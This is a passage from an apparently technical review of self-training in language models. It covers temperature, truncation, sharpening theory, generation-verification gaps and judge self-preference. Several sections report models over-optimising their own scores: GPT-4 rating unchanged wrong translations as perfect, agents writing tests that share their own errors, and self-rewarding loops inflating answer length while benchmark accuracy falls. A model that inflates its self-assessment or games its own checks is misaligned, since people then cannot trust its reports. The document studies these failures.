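| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.6 | 34.0% → 41.5% | 41.0% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 1.6 | 42.4% → 55.3% | 53.5% → 71.6% |
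| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1.1 | 54.5% → 57.8% | 67.5% → 71.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 1.2 | 66.1% → 68.2% | 76.7% → 80.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.2 | 69.1% → 74.4% | 86.1% → 88.0% |

All six models improved. On hard problems, Qwen3-30B-Instruct's pass@5 rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. In the four Qwen models, pass@5 rose by more than pass@1, the opposite of what narrowing would produce. Memorisation is also an unlikely explanation, since the test problems were not in the training set, which contained no verified solutions.

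The sizes of the gains are harder to compare. Based on the published batch sizes, the instruct models made about eight passes over their samples and the Qwen thinking models made about one. The trained GPT-OSS-20B was tested with truncation and its baseline without, so part of its gain may come from the test settings.

### Forks and locks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a *lock*, only one or very few tokens are right. After `if n ==`, for example, only a particular value is correct, but the model still gives many wrong tokens a little probability each. At a *fork*, several continuations are reasonable. The body of a function might begin with a loop, a recursive call or a new data structure, and each leads to a different solution.

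A low temperature reduces errors at locks, where only one token is right, but makes the model choose the same continuation each time at forks, where several would work. A high temperature adds variety at forks but causes more errors at locks, so any single temperature is a compromise. In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) found independently that high temperatures reduce accuracy in mathematics because they produce wrong tokens at sensitive positions. They trained a small classifier to predict where random sampling is risky, used greedy decoding there and a high temperature elsewhere, and got a better trade-off between quality and variety.

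Self-distillation can treat the two kinds of position differently because truncation keeps few tokens at a lock and more at a fork. Let $S$ be the set of tokens that survive truncation at some position, and $K$ the total probability that the model in training gives to $S$. Up to a constant, Zhang and colleagues split the training loss there into three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log K \;+\; (1-T)\,H_{1/T}(p_S) \;+\; T\, D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_{S,T})$$

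Here $p_S$ is the model's distribution within $S$, $p_{S,T}$ is the same distribution at temperature T, and $q$ is the distribution that the training samples came from. $H_{1/T}$ is a Rényi entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability:

$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_v p(v)^\alpha$$

- The first term moves probability from the discarded tokens to the surviving ones. Discarded tokens never appear in the training data, so this pressure never completely stops.
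- The second term changes the balance among the survivors. When T is above 1, the factor $1-T$ is negative, so a more even distribution lowers the loss. When T is below 1, a sharper one does.
- The third term keeps the survivors' relative probabilities close to the original model's preferences.

At T = 1 without truncation, the first two terms vanish and the third starts at zero, so training again changes nothing. At a lock, only one or two tokens survive truncation, so there is almost nothing to even out and training mainly removes wrong tokens. At a fork, the second term can make the probabilities of several good branches more equal.

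Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial task with a vocabulary of 16 tokens, where success required the right token at a starting position, at one fork and at three locks. Training raised the correct token's probability at each lock from 75% to 95%. The highest achievable success rate rose from 8.3% to 13.8%, and the test temperature that achieved it rose from 0.64 to 2.09. Because the model was less likely to choose a wrong token at the locks, it could sample more randomly at the fork. The training temperature was 0.9, so the benefit came from truncation rather than from a high training temperature. Qwen3-30B-Instruct showed the same pattern. After training, it gave less total probability to unlikely tokens, and raising the test temperature left it more options among the likely ones.

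### Effective temperature

The multiplication rule also links training to testing. If a model learns from samples at $T_{\text{train}}$ and then answers at $T_{\text{eval}}$, exact fitting without truncation makes it behave like the original model at

$$T_{\text{eff}} = T_{\text{train}} \times T_{\text{eval}}$$

Zhang and colleagues tried five training temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0 on Qwen3-30B-Instruct, with test temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. Without truncation in training, a curve in $T_{\text{eff}}$ alone explained about 75% of the variation in scores and peaked near $T_{\text{eff}}$ = 1.2. With truncation, the best of these runs, which were shorter than the main one, reached 49.7% at $T_{\text{train}}$ = 2.0 and $T_{\text{eval}}$ = 1.1, higher than any run without truncation.

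Changing only the sampling temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct hardly helped. It scored between 41.3% and 43.5% at every temperature tried. Training beat temperature tuning by 5.8 points for the 4B instruct model, but by only 1.1 and 2.2 points for the two Qwen thinking models.

Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary decoding can't match the training because it applies the same temperature and cut-off rule to fixed probabilities at every position, while training changes the probabilities themselves. But their proof covers only decoders that apply the temperature and the cut-off once each. If the model fitted its training distribution exactly, a decoder could reproduce the result without training by truncating the original model's probabilities with the training settings, then applying the test settings to what remains. Any gain this two-stage decoder couldn't match would have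 to come from imperfect fitting, or from what the model learns at one position and applies at others.

### Training on gibberish

Zhang and colleagues also sampled from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at T = 2.0 with no truncation and trained on all the outputs. This should have failed, because about 62% of the outputs contained no extractable code, and even promising solutions often turned into a jumble of languages partway through.

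The model still improved, from 42.4% to 48.1% at pass@1 and from 53.5% to 64.0% at pass@5. These scores are probably somewhat inflated, because they come from the best of 100 combinations of checkpoint and test temperature, scored on the same 131 problems. But lucky selection can't explain why 62 of the 100 combinations beat the original model's pass@1. The gain depended on truncation at test time and disappeared at high test temperatures, with scores below the baseline at 1.3.

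The model can't have improved mainly by imitating correct programs, because there were too few of them. Even a sample that ends in nonsense carries information about which tokens the original model preferred at each position. Training on many such samples flattens the distribution while largely keeping the tokens' ranking, and truncation at test time removes the bad tokens that flattening made more likely.

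Training on unchecked samples can add several points, so if a loop keeps only high-scoring samples, some of its improvement may not come from the score. Measuring the score's contribution requires a comparison run on unselected samples with the same temperature and truncation. Unchecked samples don't always help, though. *Self-Verified Distillation* found that unfiltered answers made Qwen3-4B worse at coding.

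### Results outside coding

The two 30B models' scores on tests of mathematics, general coding, code understanding and general knowledge mostly changed by less than two points. Smaller models had mixed results. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 47.5% to 31.7% on shell programming. Qwen3-4B-Thinking improved by about ten points on both parts of a code-understanding test.

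Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct dropped from 4.7% to 0.3% on the same AIME because it often wrote a block of code instead of the required number. The model had carried over the answer format of its seed tasks, a kind of narrowing that coding tests can't reveal.

All of these results come from a single round. Three rounds at T = 1.6 without truncation would equal one round at T = 4.1, so there is little reason to expect the same method to work repeatedly. Truncation would slow the spread of errors, but in each round it would also remove tokens that later rounds would rarely sample again.

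### Temperature in loops that select

In reinforcement learning, temperature mainly determines which answers are compared by reward. *T1* (Hou, Lv and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B on mathematics, usually with 64 samples per problem. The reward came from outside the model, with a penalty for repetition and garbled text.

| Sampling temperature | MATH500 | AIME | Omni-MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
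| Before reinforcement learning | 77.2% | 10.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.9 | 78.2% | 19.1% | 32.0% |
| 1.1 | 84.6% | 29.0% | 37.8% |
| 1.2 | 86.4% | 29.3% | 38.6% |
| 1.3 | 84.6% | 24.3% | 36.4% |
| 1.2 with min-p | 78.8% | 11.5% | 31.6% |

Training at a temperature of 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps, even though a low temperature is usually the cautious choice for sampling a single answer. Hou and colleagues suspect that once a model starts to repeat itself or produce nonsense, a low temperature makes it unlikely to sample a coherent answer for the reward to reinforce.

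The last row is surprising after the self-distillation results. Min-p also truncates, by dropping tokens whose probability is too small compared with the top token's, yet it made collapse more likely and repetition worse. One plausible reason is the length of training. Truncation removes errors in a single round of self-distillation, but over many steps of reinforcement learning it can also remove the unlikely tokens that would have moved the model away from a bad pattern.

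The point of collapse depends on the rest of the training setup. In the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), a 32B model learned more slowly at T = 0.6 than at 1.0, but a separate mechanism kept its entropy from falling too far. The report also explains that both extremes waste samples because the model learns from differences in reward among answers to the same problem. The answers may be nearly identical or all correct at a low temperature, and all wrong at a very high one, which leaves no difference to learn from.

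A higher temperature can also help after a model's outputs have narrowed. Yang and colleagues self-trained models at T = 1.2, then resumed reinforcement learning with an outside check on answers. Qwen3-8B-Base then averaged 36.6% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.3% with ordinary training and 35.9% when they only raised the sampling temperature to 1.2. Its pass@8 was 54.7%, compared with 51.6% and 52.7% respectively. Self-training at the higher temperature worked slightly better than only sampling at it, but the results come from one intervention in each of two small models.

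### Varied plans instead of random tokens

Raising the temperature varies the tokens, but two solutions can differ in many tokens and still use the same method. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, looked for variety in the methods instead. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct on hard programming problems, defined as those the model solved at most twice in 64 attempts.

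With four ordinary samples for each of 1,833 training problems, the model solved 42 problems at a temperature of 0.85, 64 at 1.5, and 34 at 2.5, where the outputs had degraded.

They then had the model plan before solving each problem. In one method, Verbalized Sampling (VS), the model lists several approaches with estimated probabilities. In the other, GROOT, it draws a tree of the decisions involved in a solution and picks different paths through it. The model then writes a solution for each plan. They trained the model on each solution paired with the original problem, without the plan, so that it learns to produce unaided what it had previously produced only with a plan. The no-change result doesn't apply, because the samples come from a different prompt. With four samples per problem, GROOT solved 155 of the training problems.

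After one round of training, Gurung and colleagues tested the models on hard problems from two other benchmarks. Except in the rows marked "incorrect only", they trained the models on solutions that passed the problems' tests, so the filter was external to the model.

| Training data | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| 4 ordinary samples per problem | 0.2% | 5.2% |
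| 64 ordinary samples, T = 1.5 | 0.3% | 7.9% |
| 4 GROOT samples | 1.4% | 15.5% |
| 4 VS samples | 1.8% | 17.5% |
| 4 GROOT samples, incorrect only | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| 4 VS samples, incorrect only | 1.1% | 14.8% |

The number of correct examples doesn't explain the difference, since the 64-sample run at T = 1.5 had 1,080, while GROOT had 220 and VS had 194. Training on wrong but varied solutions even beat training on correct but ordinary ones. As with the gibberish, correctness helped less than one would expect, though here it did add about three points.

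The gains in variety came with a small drop in single-attempt accuracy. Over the full benchmarks, which include easy problems, training lowered pass@1 from 21.8% to 20.6% with GROOT and 20.9% with VS, but raised pass@64 from 34.3% to 40.9% and 42.0%. The trained models could solve more problems within 64 attempts, which is the reverse of narrowing. In a second model, Nemotron3-Nano-4B, varied plans also gave a better starting point for reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, however, the model trained on ordinary samples had caught up on hard problems, with a pass@64 of 33.3% against 33.6% for VS and 31.0% for GROOT.

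GROOT's planning and solving steps responded differently to temperature. Raising the planning temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the number of training problems solved from 146 to 169. Raising the solving temperature helped only up to 1.0, and at 2.0 GROOT solved only 141. Most of the points where several continuations could work are in the plan, and most of the points where few tokens would be correct are in the code, so separating the two steps lets each have its own temperature.

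## When does a model's own score say anything about quality?

In the planning experiments, test cases identified the programs that worked. A purely self-scored loop has no test cases, and by the data processing argument it can't add information that the model lacks. Self-scoring can still help if the model rates answers better than it writes them, because it may then give high scores to good answers that it rarely produces. Huang and colleagues work out the consequences of this possibility in their sharpening theory.

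### The sharpening objective

A sharpened model $\hat\pi$ gives, for nearly every task, the answer that the original model scores highest:

$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_y \; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

When the score is the log-probability of the whole answer, the highest-scoring answer is the model's single most likely one. Greedy decoding doesn't necessarily find it, because it picks the most likely token at each step. Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. After A there are ten equally likely ways to continue, so each complete solution has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete solution has a probability of 36%. Greedy decoding starts with A and ends with a 6% answer. Random sampling produces the 36% answer about once in three attempts, and comparing the samples' likelihoods then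 ranks it first.

In the same example, sharpening has a different effect from lowering the temperature. Sampling the first token at T = 0.5 raises the probability of A from 60% to 69%. Reinforcement learning with this score and a penalty of $\beta = 1$ would instead square the probabilities of complete answers, which raises the leading B answer from 36% to about 78%. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this kind of gain computational, because the model has learned no new facts.

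The effect of repeated rounds depends on which model's log-probability is used as the score. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses loops in which each round uses the current model's. With exact fitting and $\beta = 1$, each round squares the current probabilities, so five rounds raise the original ones to the 32nd power. If every round used the original model's log-probability instead, five rounds would raise them only to the sixth power.

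Formally, a model is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-sharpened if it gives a top-scoring answer at least $1-\delta$ probability on all but a share $\epsilon$ of tasks. In practice, a probability above one half for the whole answer is enough for greedy decoding to find it, because each of its tokens must then also have a probability above one half at its own step.

### Coverage

Selection can only pick a top-scoring answer if the model produces it in the first place. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, where $y^*(x)$ is the top-scoring answer to task $x$:

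$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

A large coefficient means poor coverage. If the top answer has probability 1% on every task, the coefficient is 100, and the model needs 100 draws on average to produce it once. Because the coefficient is an average over tasks, a few hard tasks can make it large. If the top answer has probability 50% on nine tasks out of ten and 0.1% on the tenth, the coefficient is about 102. Fifty draws would almost certainly find the top answer on the nine easy tasks, but only 5% of the time on the tenth.

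For fine-tuning on best-of-N winners, Huang and colleagues prove that the share of tasks on which the trained model falls short is at most, up to constant and logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{\log|\Pi|}{\delta\, n} + \frac{C_{\text{cov}}}{N}$$

Here $n$ is the number of seed tasks, $N$ is the number of samples per task, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different models that training could produce. The first term is the usual error from learning on a limited set of examples, including error from memorisation, and it shrinks with more seed tasks. The second term shrinks only with more samples per task or better coverage.

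They also prove a worst-case lower bound: any method that learns about the model only by sampling answers and reading their likelihoods needs a total number of samples that grows almost in proportion to the coverage coefficient and to $1/\epsilon^2$. Halving the share of failed tasks therefore takes about four times as many samples. Best-of-N fine-tuning comes close to this bound, so no other way of filtering a fixed number of samples per task could do much better in general.

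Two methods improve on this bound. Drawing more samples on the tasks that need them reduces the dependence on $\epsilon$ from $1/\epsilon^2$ to $1/\epsilon$. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can remove the dependence on coverage, but the proof assumes that the model has a convenient mathematical structure and that its top answer scores clearly higher than the second.

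These theorems show how a loop can reach its highest-scoring answers, but they assume that those answers are good. If that assumption is false, a model that has fully sharpened has over-optimised its own score. Full sharpening also narrows the model's output to a single answer per prompt.

### Is the likeliest answer the right one?

Huang and colleagues tested whether a model's own likelihood scores could pick out better answers, using seven models and six tasks covering school mathematics, logic and multiple-choice science. For each question, they sampled 50 answers at temperature 1 and kept the one with the highest likelihood. This was more accurate than taking a single sample for every pairing of model and task. It also beat greedy decoding for at least one model on every task and on at least one task for every model, but it did worse than greedy decoding for some pairings. Accuracy mostly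 stopped rising at 10 or 20 samples.

In some pairings of model and task, accuracy fell as N grew, for one of two reasons. Some models, such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, were too weak on the task for their likelihoods to be very informative. With gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the likeliest answers were short ones that skipped the written reasoning. Short answers tend to have higher likelihoods because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. At an average of 90% per token, a 20-token answer has a probability of 12% and a 100-token answer about 0.003%. More search raises the score and lowers the accuracy, which is over-optimisation without any training. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length, or taking a majority vote, generally gave larger gains.

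Almost every question had at least one correct answer among its 50 samples. This means little for true-or-false and four-option questions, because guessing would produce one too. On the mathematics tasks, it suggests that a lack of correct samples wasn't the main obstacle and that a better score could have identified more of them.

Training a model on its own top-scoring outputs preserved part of the gain from best-of-50 selection. Phi-3.5-Mini improved over its own greedy decoding by 19% on MATH, a set of competition problems, by 12% on logic questions and by 2% on GSM8K. Mistral-7B improved by 9% on MATH, plus or minus 6. Huang and colleagues chose pairings of model and task that had looked promising in the best-of-50 test and reported the best checkpoint from each run, so these are favourable cases.

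### The generation-verification gap

Likelihood is only one possible self-score. Song and colleagues evaluate any score by how much filtering with it improves the answers. Let $J(f)$ be the average quality of the answers from a generator $f$, and let $f[w_g]$ be the same answers after a verifier $g$ has reweighted them. The *generation-verification gap* is

$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w_g]) - J(f)$$

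In a self-scored loop, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. A simple filter gives weight 1 to the answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. For a single task, with $u$ as the true quality of an answer, a line of algebra turns the definition into

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, u)}{\mathbb{E}[w]}$$

where both the covariance and the average run over the model's own answers to that task. The gap is positive exactly when better answers tend to get higher weights.

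The size of the gap also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. A strict judge and a lenient one may both accept 90% of right answers.

| Accuracy before filtering | Judge accepts 60% of wrong answers | Judge accepts 10% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.3% | 32.1% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| 90% | 93.1% | 98.8% |

The lenient judge helps somewhat when the model's accuracy is 50%, but it is almost useless on hard problems, where wrong answers outnumber right ones 19 to 1. At 90% accuracy, no judge can add more than 10 percentage points. Song and colleagues define a *relative gap* to compare models at different levels. It divides each task's gap by the distance between the model's average quality and a perfect score.

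The experiment sampled 128 answers per question, at a temperature of 0.7, from base models (those without instruction tuning) in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model scored every answer once. The experiment measured the gap by filtering alone, before any training, so changes in answer format couldn't inflate it.

On two mathematics benchmarks, the smallest models had no gap under nearly all judging methods, even though they got a fair number of answers right. Among larger models, the relative gap grew roughly linearly with the logarithm of pre-training compute for some judging methods, such as a reasoned score from 1 to 10. The absolute gap showed no such trend. When one model judged another's answers, a stronger verifier widened the gap and a stronger generator narrowed it, since a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot.

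Judging methods also differed more than one would expect given their similar purposes. For Qwen-2 72B, three methods used separately gave gaps of 2.4, 2.5 and 2.1 points, while keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

### Trivia and Sudoku

A gap in mathematics doesn't guarantee one elsewhere, as the results for the Qwen-2 family show.

| | 1.5B | 7B | 72B |
|---|---|---|---|
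| Trivia: accuracy | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Trivia: gap in points | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Sudoku: accuracy | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Sudoku: gap in points | 0.0 | −0.1 | 17.0 |

Song and colleagues had expected the trivia result. A model that can't name an election's winner can't check a proposed name either, so its score adds nothing. The Sudoku result is more surprising, because the puzzles were only four squares by four and checking a finished grid is much easier than filling it in, yet only models of about 70 billion parameters had a useful gap. For Qwen-2 72B, filtering nearly tripled accuracy. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' pre-training data included plenty of worked examples of checking mathematics but hardly any of checking Sudoku. If that's right, whether a model has learned to check a task matters more than how easy the task is to check in principle.

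They also ran the full loop on Qwen-1.5 models from 7B to 72B. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about equally fast at every size. Pass@k rose over the rounds at small k and fell at large k, so the models' answers had become less varied while their ordinary accuracy improved.

Their warning about answer formats is based on results from the first round of training. After that round, the 7B and 14B models were more accurate than the filtered answers they had trained on, which selection alone can't explain. Before training, some correct answers had lost marks because they weren't in the required format. This no longer happened after the first round, so part of the apparent improvement was only better formatting.

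### What newer models change

The trivia result needs the most revision. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught invented facts to eight open models and tracked how well they could answer questions about the facts and judge whether proposed answers were right. Every model could judge answers about a fact before it could produce the answer itself. The ability to judge also declined less when training moved on to other facts. With enough exposure, the two abilities mostly converged.

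Large commercial models show the same pattern on real facts. GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the final score of basketball games from around 2013. When given a score to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%.

That "if" may not hold, because the researchers made up the wrong scores, and a model's own wrong answers are probably harder for it to reject. Another of their tests supports this suspicion, since the models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held the same chart position a week earlier or later. Davidson and colleagues didn't filter models' own samples, so Song's near-zero gap on trivia may well hold for newer models too. But the explanation for that gap, that checking a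 fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it, no longer works in general.

A model's own score can also fail to distinguish current answers from outdated ones. When Davidson and colleagues retrained a model on a new answer to an old question, it started giving the new answer but still accepted both as correct.

The conclusion about small models has also become less certain. Qi and colleagues still found a size threshold on their logic puzzles. Their smallest model often failed to recognise correct answers, and its feedback frequently led to right solutions being changed into wrong ones. Models of 12B and above came closer to the results of training on true labels. But Qi and colleagues also cite successful self-training at 1.5B and 3B, and suspect that the threshold depends on the subject and the model family. Yang and colleagues' survey similarly concludes that the gap between generation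 and verification varies with the difficulty of the problem and the abilities of both generator and verifier.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found little sign that training a model to answer better also makes it a better judge. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on mathematics with an answer key, either to solve problems or only to judge their own solutions. They then tested how accurately each model judged another model's solutions.

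| | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve problems produced a clear improvement in judgement only in the 7B model, and made the 3B model's judgement worse. Learning to judge improved problem-solving about as much as direct training did, and the 7B model then needed only about a quarter as many tokens per problem. The labels came from an answer key, so this wasn't self-scored training. The left half of the table is discouraging for a self-scored loop, because it shows that the generator can improve while the judge doesn't. In Song's mixed pairings, a better generator with the same judge had a smaller gap.

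### Errors that generator and judge share

The answers and the scores come from the same weights, so a mistaken belief can affect both. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and a misconception causes the rest of its answers to be wrong. If the misconception also affects its scoring, it might accept 80% of the wrong answers and 60% of the right ones. Filtering then lowers the share of correct answers from 30% to 24%, and drawing more samples doesn't help.

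A model's judgement of its own work can also be unreliable when it takes the form of tests. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026) studies agents that write both a program and the tests for it. The tests can contain the same wrong assumption as the program, and passing them then proves little. In the experiments, results on the agents' own tests persistently differed from results on hidden tests.

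*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on translating sentences into English from Yoruba and three other languages. Each model listed the errors in its own translations and revised the translations, keeping a revision only if it scored it higher than the previous version. Over ten rounds, GPT-4 and Gemini gave their translations higher and higher scores, but an automatic metric that compares translations with a human reference found no improvement.

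One of the Yoruba sentences describes four-month-old mice that are no longer diabetic, but GPT-4 first translated it as describing four rats developing diabetes. On a scale from −25 to 0, GPT-4 and a human rater both gave this translation −11. After two rewrites, the translation still described rats developing diabetes and the human score was still −11, but GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0. Across 50 sentences, the amount by which GPT-4 overrated its translations relative to the human rater grew from 8.1 points to 14.6. The rewrites made the translations more fluent but not more accurate.

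Xu and colleagues also picked the best of k samples by self-score, as a training loop would. For LLaMA2-7B, the overrating grew from 8.8 points with one sample to 20.9 with 32. Some of that increase would occur even with an unbiased judge, because the highest of 32 noisy scores usually contains an upward error. Whatever the cause, a loop that selects this way trains on overrated samples. The models in this study are old. The largest LLaMA2 model stopped inflating its scores after about five rounds, while the smaller ones continued.

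### Do judges favour their own answers?

Much of the later research measures *self-preference*, the tendency of a judge to favour its own answers over those of other models. In a self-training loop, every candidate comes from the same model, so a judge that adds five points to all its own answers doesn't change their ranking. Best-of-N selection is therefore unaffected, but a filter with a fixed threshold would let more bad answers through. A judge that favours its most typical answers over its best ones is a greater danger.

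Recent models show self-preference, at least by some measures. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from practising doctors and then rank all eight answers with the models' names hidden. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for a small Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the names weakened it slightly, so the judges were probably responding to familiar style or content rather than to authorship. However, the planned review by physicians is incomplete, so each judge's rankings can only be compared with those of other models. The same gap would appear if GPT-5.6 Sol had noticed real merits in its answers that the other judges missed.

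Other evidence suggests that style contributes to self-preference. Xu and colleagues had three models paraphrase another system's translations. Quality fell, but all three models' scores became more generous relative to the reference metric, including those of GPT-4 and Gemini, which had underrated the originals. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used three outside models as a reference, found that both the style of an answer and the judge's own post-training data influence self-preference. Using a related model as the judge may not help much, since earlier studies collected in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them.

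Not every study finds self-preference. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), seven of ten recent judges rated their own selections above those of others on average, but no self-preference remained after the analysis accounted for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good from bad.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) offer the best explanation for the disagreement in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. The usual test counts how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer to another model's right one. But the judge got these questions wrong, so it may not know which answer is right. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with a third model's wrong answer and repeated the comparison. Over 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for about 90% of the apparent self-preference. Some real self-preference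 remained, mostly in larger models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% probability of being the better choice, 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers.

That is mostly good news for someone comparing models on a leaderboard, but it's less reassuring for a self-training loop. On the questions it got wrong, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured the wrong answer more often than not, and training on that answer does the same damage whether the cause is bias or ignorance. The unreliable judgements are also concentrated on the questions where the model has most to learn.

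### What stricter self-checking adds

Several different judgements might be more reliable than one. *Self-Verified Distillation* tests this with Qwen3 models and unanswered questions in mathematics, science and programming. The model wrote eight solutions to each question and checked each one in three ways. It reconstructed the question from the solution and compared it with the original, checked the solution's facts and logic, and judged whether the solution was correct overall. The model repeated every check five times, and a single failure excluded a solution.

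Training on unfiltered programming solutions had made Qwen3-4B worse, but with the best filter settings it scored 4.2 and 6.7 points above the original model on the two test sets. In mathematics, both the kind of check and the number of repeats mattered. The simpler filter in this table checked only whether the solution was correct, also five times.

| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2026 | HMMT |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.3% | 39.3% |
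| Trained with the correctness question only | 64.7% | 43.7% |
| Trained with all three checks | 69.3% | 46.0% |

The average gain is 8.4 points with all three checks and 4.9 with the simpler one. The abstract's figure of 16.7 points for mathematics is the sum of the gains on the two benchmarks. Both benchmarks are small competitions, so a few problems make up much of the difference. Still, the result agrees with Song's finding that different judging methods make different mistakes and work better together. Reconstructing the question may help because a solution can be sound but answer the wrong question.

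The method also improved Qwen3-8B, by 4.6 points in mathematics, 2.7 in science and 5.0 in programming. Qwen3-0.6B gained 3.2 points in mathematics, which goes against the earlier finding that models of that size can't benefit from their own scores. But its score on HLE, a very hard general exam, fell from 12.3% to 11.4%. This is weak evidence of harm, because the untrained 0.6B model had scored higher on HLE than either of the larger models, which suggests that scores on it probably depend partly on luck.

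Filtering can also be too strict. When the model wrote only a few solutions per question, repeating the checks more often could leave too few to train on. A strict filter therefore needs a large pool of solutions. This is the coverage problem again, because training requires a pool that contains good answers and a judge that accepts some of them.

The experiment also compared training with running the same filter on every test question. The trained model needs one model call per question instead of the filter's maximum of 168, yet it scored higher in five of six comparisons, mostly by one or two points. A model that only imitated the filter's choices should not beat the filter, so training probably added something besides selection. Song's results suggest that better formatting is one possibility.

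### The score has to work within each task

A model's scores can predict correctness across questions without helping to select the better answers to any one question. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 10% right. The model gives every answer to an easy question 8 out of 10 and every answer to a hard one 3. Across all the questions, the scores predict correctness well, since 90% of the right answers have an 8 and 90% of the wrong ones have a 3. But all the answers to the same question have the same score, so the model can't pick out the better ones and the gap is zero.

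A filter that keeps answers scored above 5 would raise the accuracy of the training set from 50% to 90%, but only by removing the hard questions. The model would train on answers no better than those it already gives.

Huang and colleagues show that correct answers to MATH problems have higher likelihoods than incorrect ones, but their plot uses only one answer per problem, so the gap could partly reflect differences in problem difficulty. Their best-of-50 results are stronger evidence for self-scores, because there the score was used to choose between answers to the same problem.

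A self-score helps only if it correlates with quality among the model's own answers to the same task. If there is no correlation, selecting answers by score doesn't change their average quality, though it can still make the outputs less varied if the score tracks something else, such as length. If the correlation is negative, each round of selection makes the model worse while its scores go up. Within a single benchmark, the correlation can be positive on some questions and negative on others, and it is impossible to tell which are which from the self-scores alone.

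## Why do gains from self-scoring level off or collapse after repeated rounds?

Selecting outputs by self-score moves a model towards whichever outputs score best on each question, whether or not they are correct, and later rounds push it further in the same direction. Gains usually shrink after a few rounds, and in long runs accuracy often collapses.

### Two early loops

In the 2023 self-training loop by Singh and colleagues, the gap between accuracy on training problems and on new ones widened even though an answer key kept wrong solutions out of the training set. On new mathematics problems, the largest model scored 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. Later rounds of programming training also lowered accuracy on HumanEval, a separate test. The widening gap reflects memorisation, which correct labels don't prevent because a model can learn a correct solution by heart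 without learning the method.

The extra rounds in mathematics helped somewhat, since a single round with three times as many solutions per problem reached only 40.3%. Restarting from the original model each round also helped. Continuing from the previous round's model did about as well on the programming task used for training, but substantially worse on HumanEval.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama 2 70B on answers it had written and scored itself. They first fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of judging that agreed with human rankings. In each later round, the model wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each answer three times on a five-point scale. They then used DPO to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one.

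| | Human examples only | First self-scored round | Second self-scored round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, judged by GPT-4 | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 57.5% | 54.5% | 53.1% |

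The model got better at writing answers and slightly better at judging them. Most of its skill as a judge came from people, since it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time without the judging examples. Answers more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the higher win rates. In a blind comparison of answers to 50 prompts, they also preferred the later models. But the model got slightly worse on the two tests with answer keys. Yuan and colleagues also used another company's model, Claude 2, to help decide when to stop each round of training, so the loop wasn't purely self-scored.

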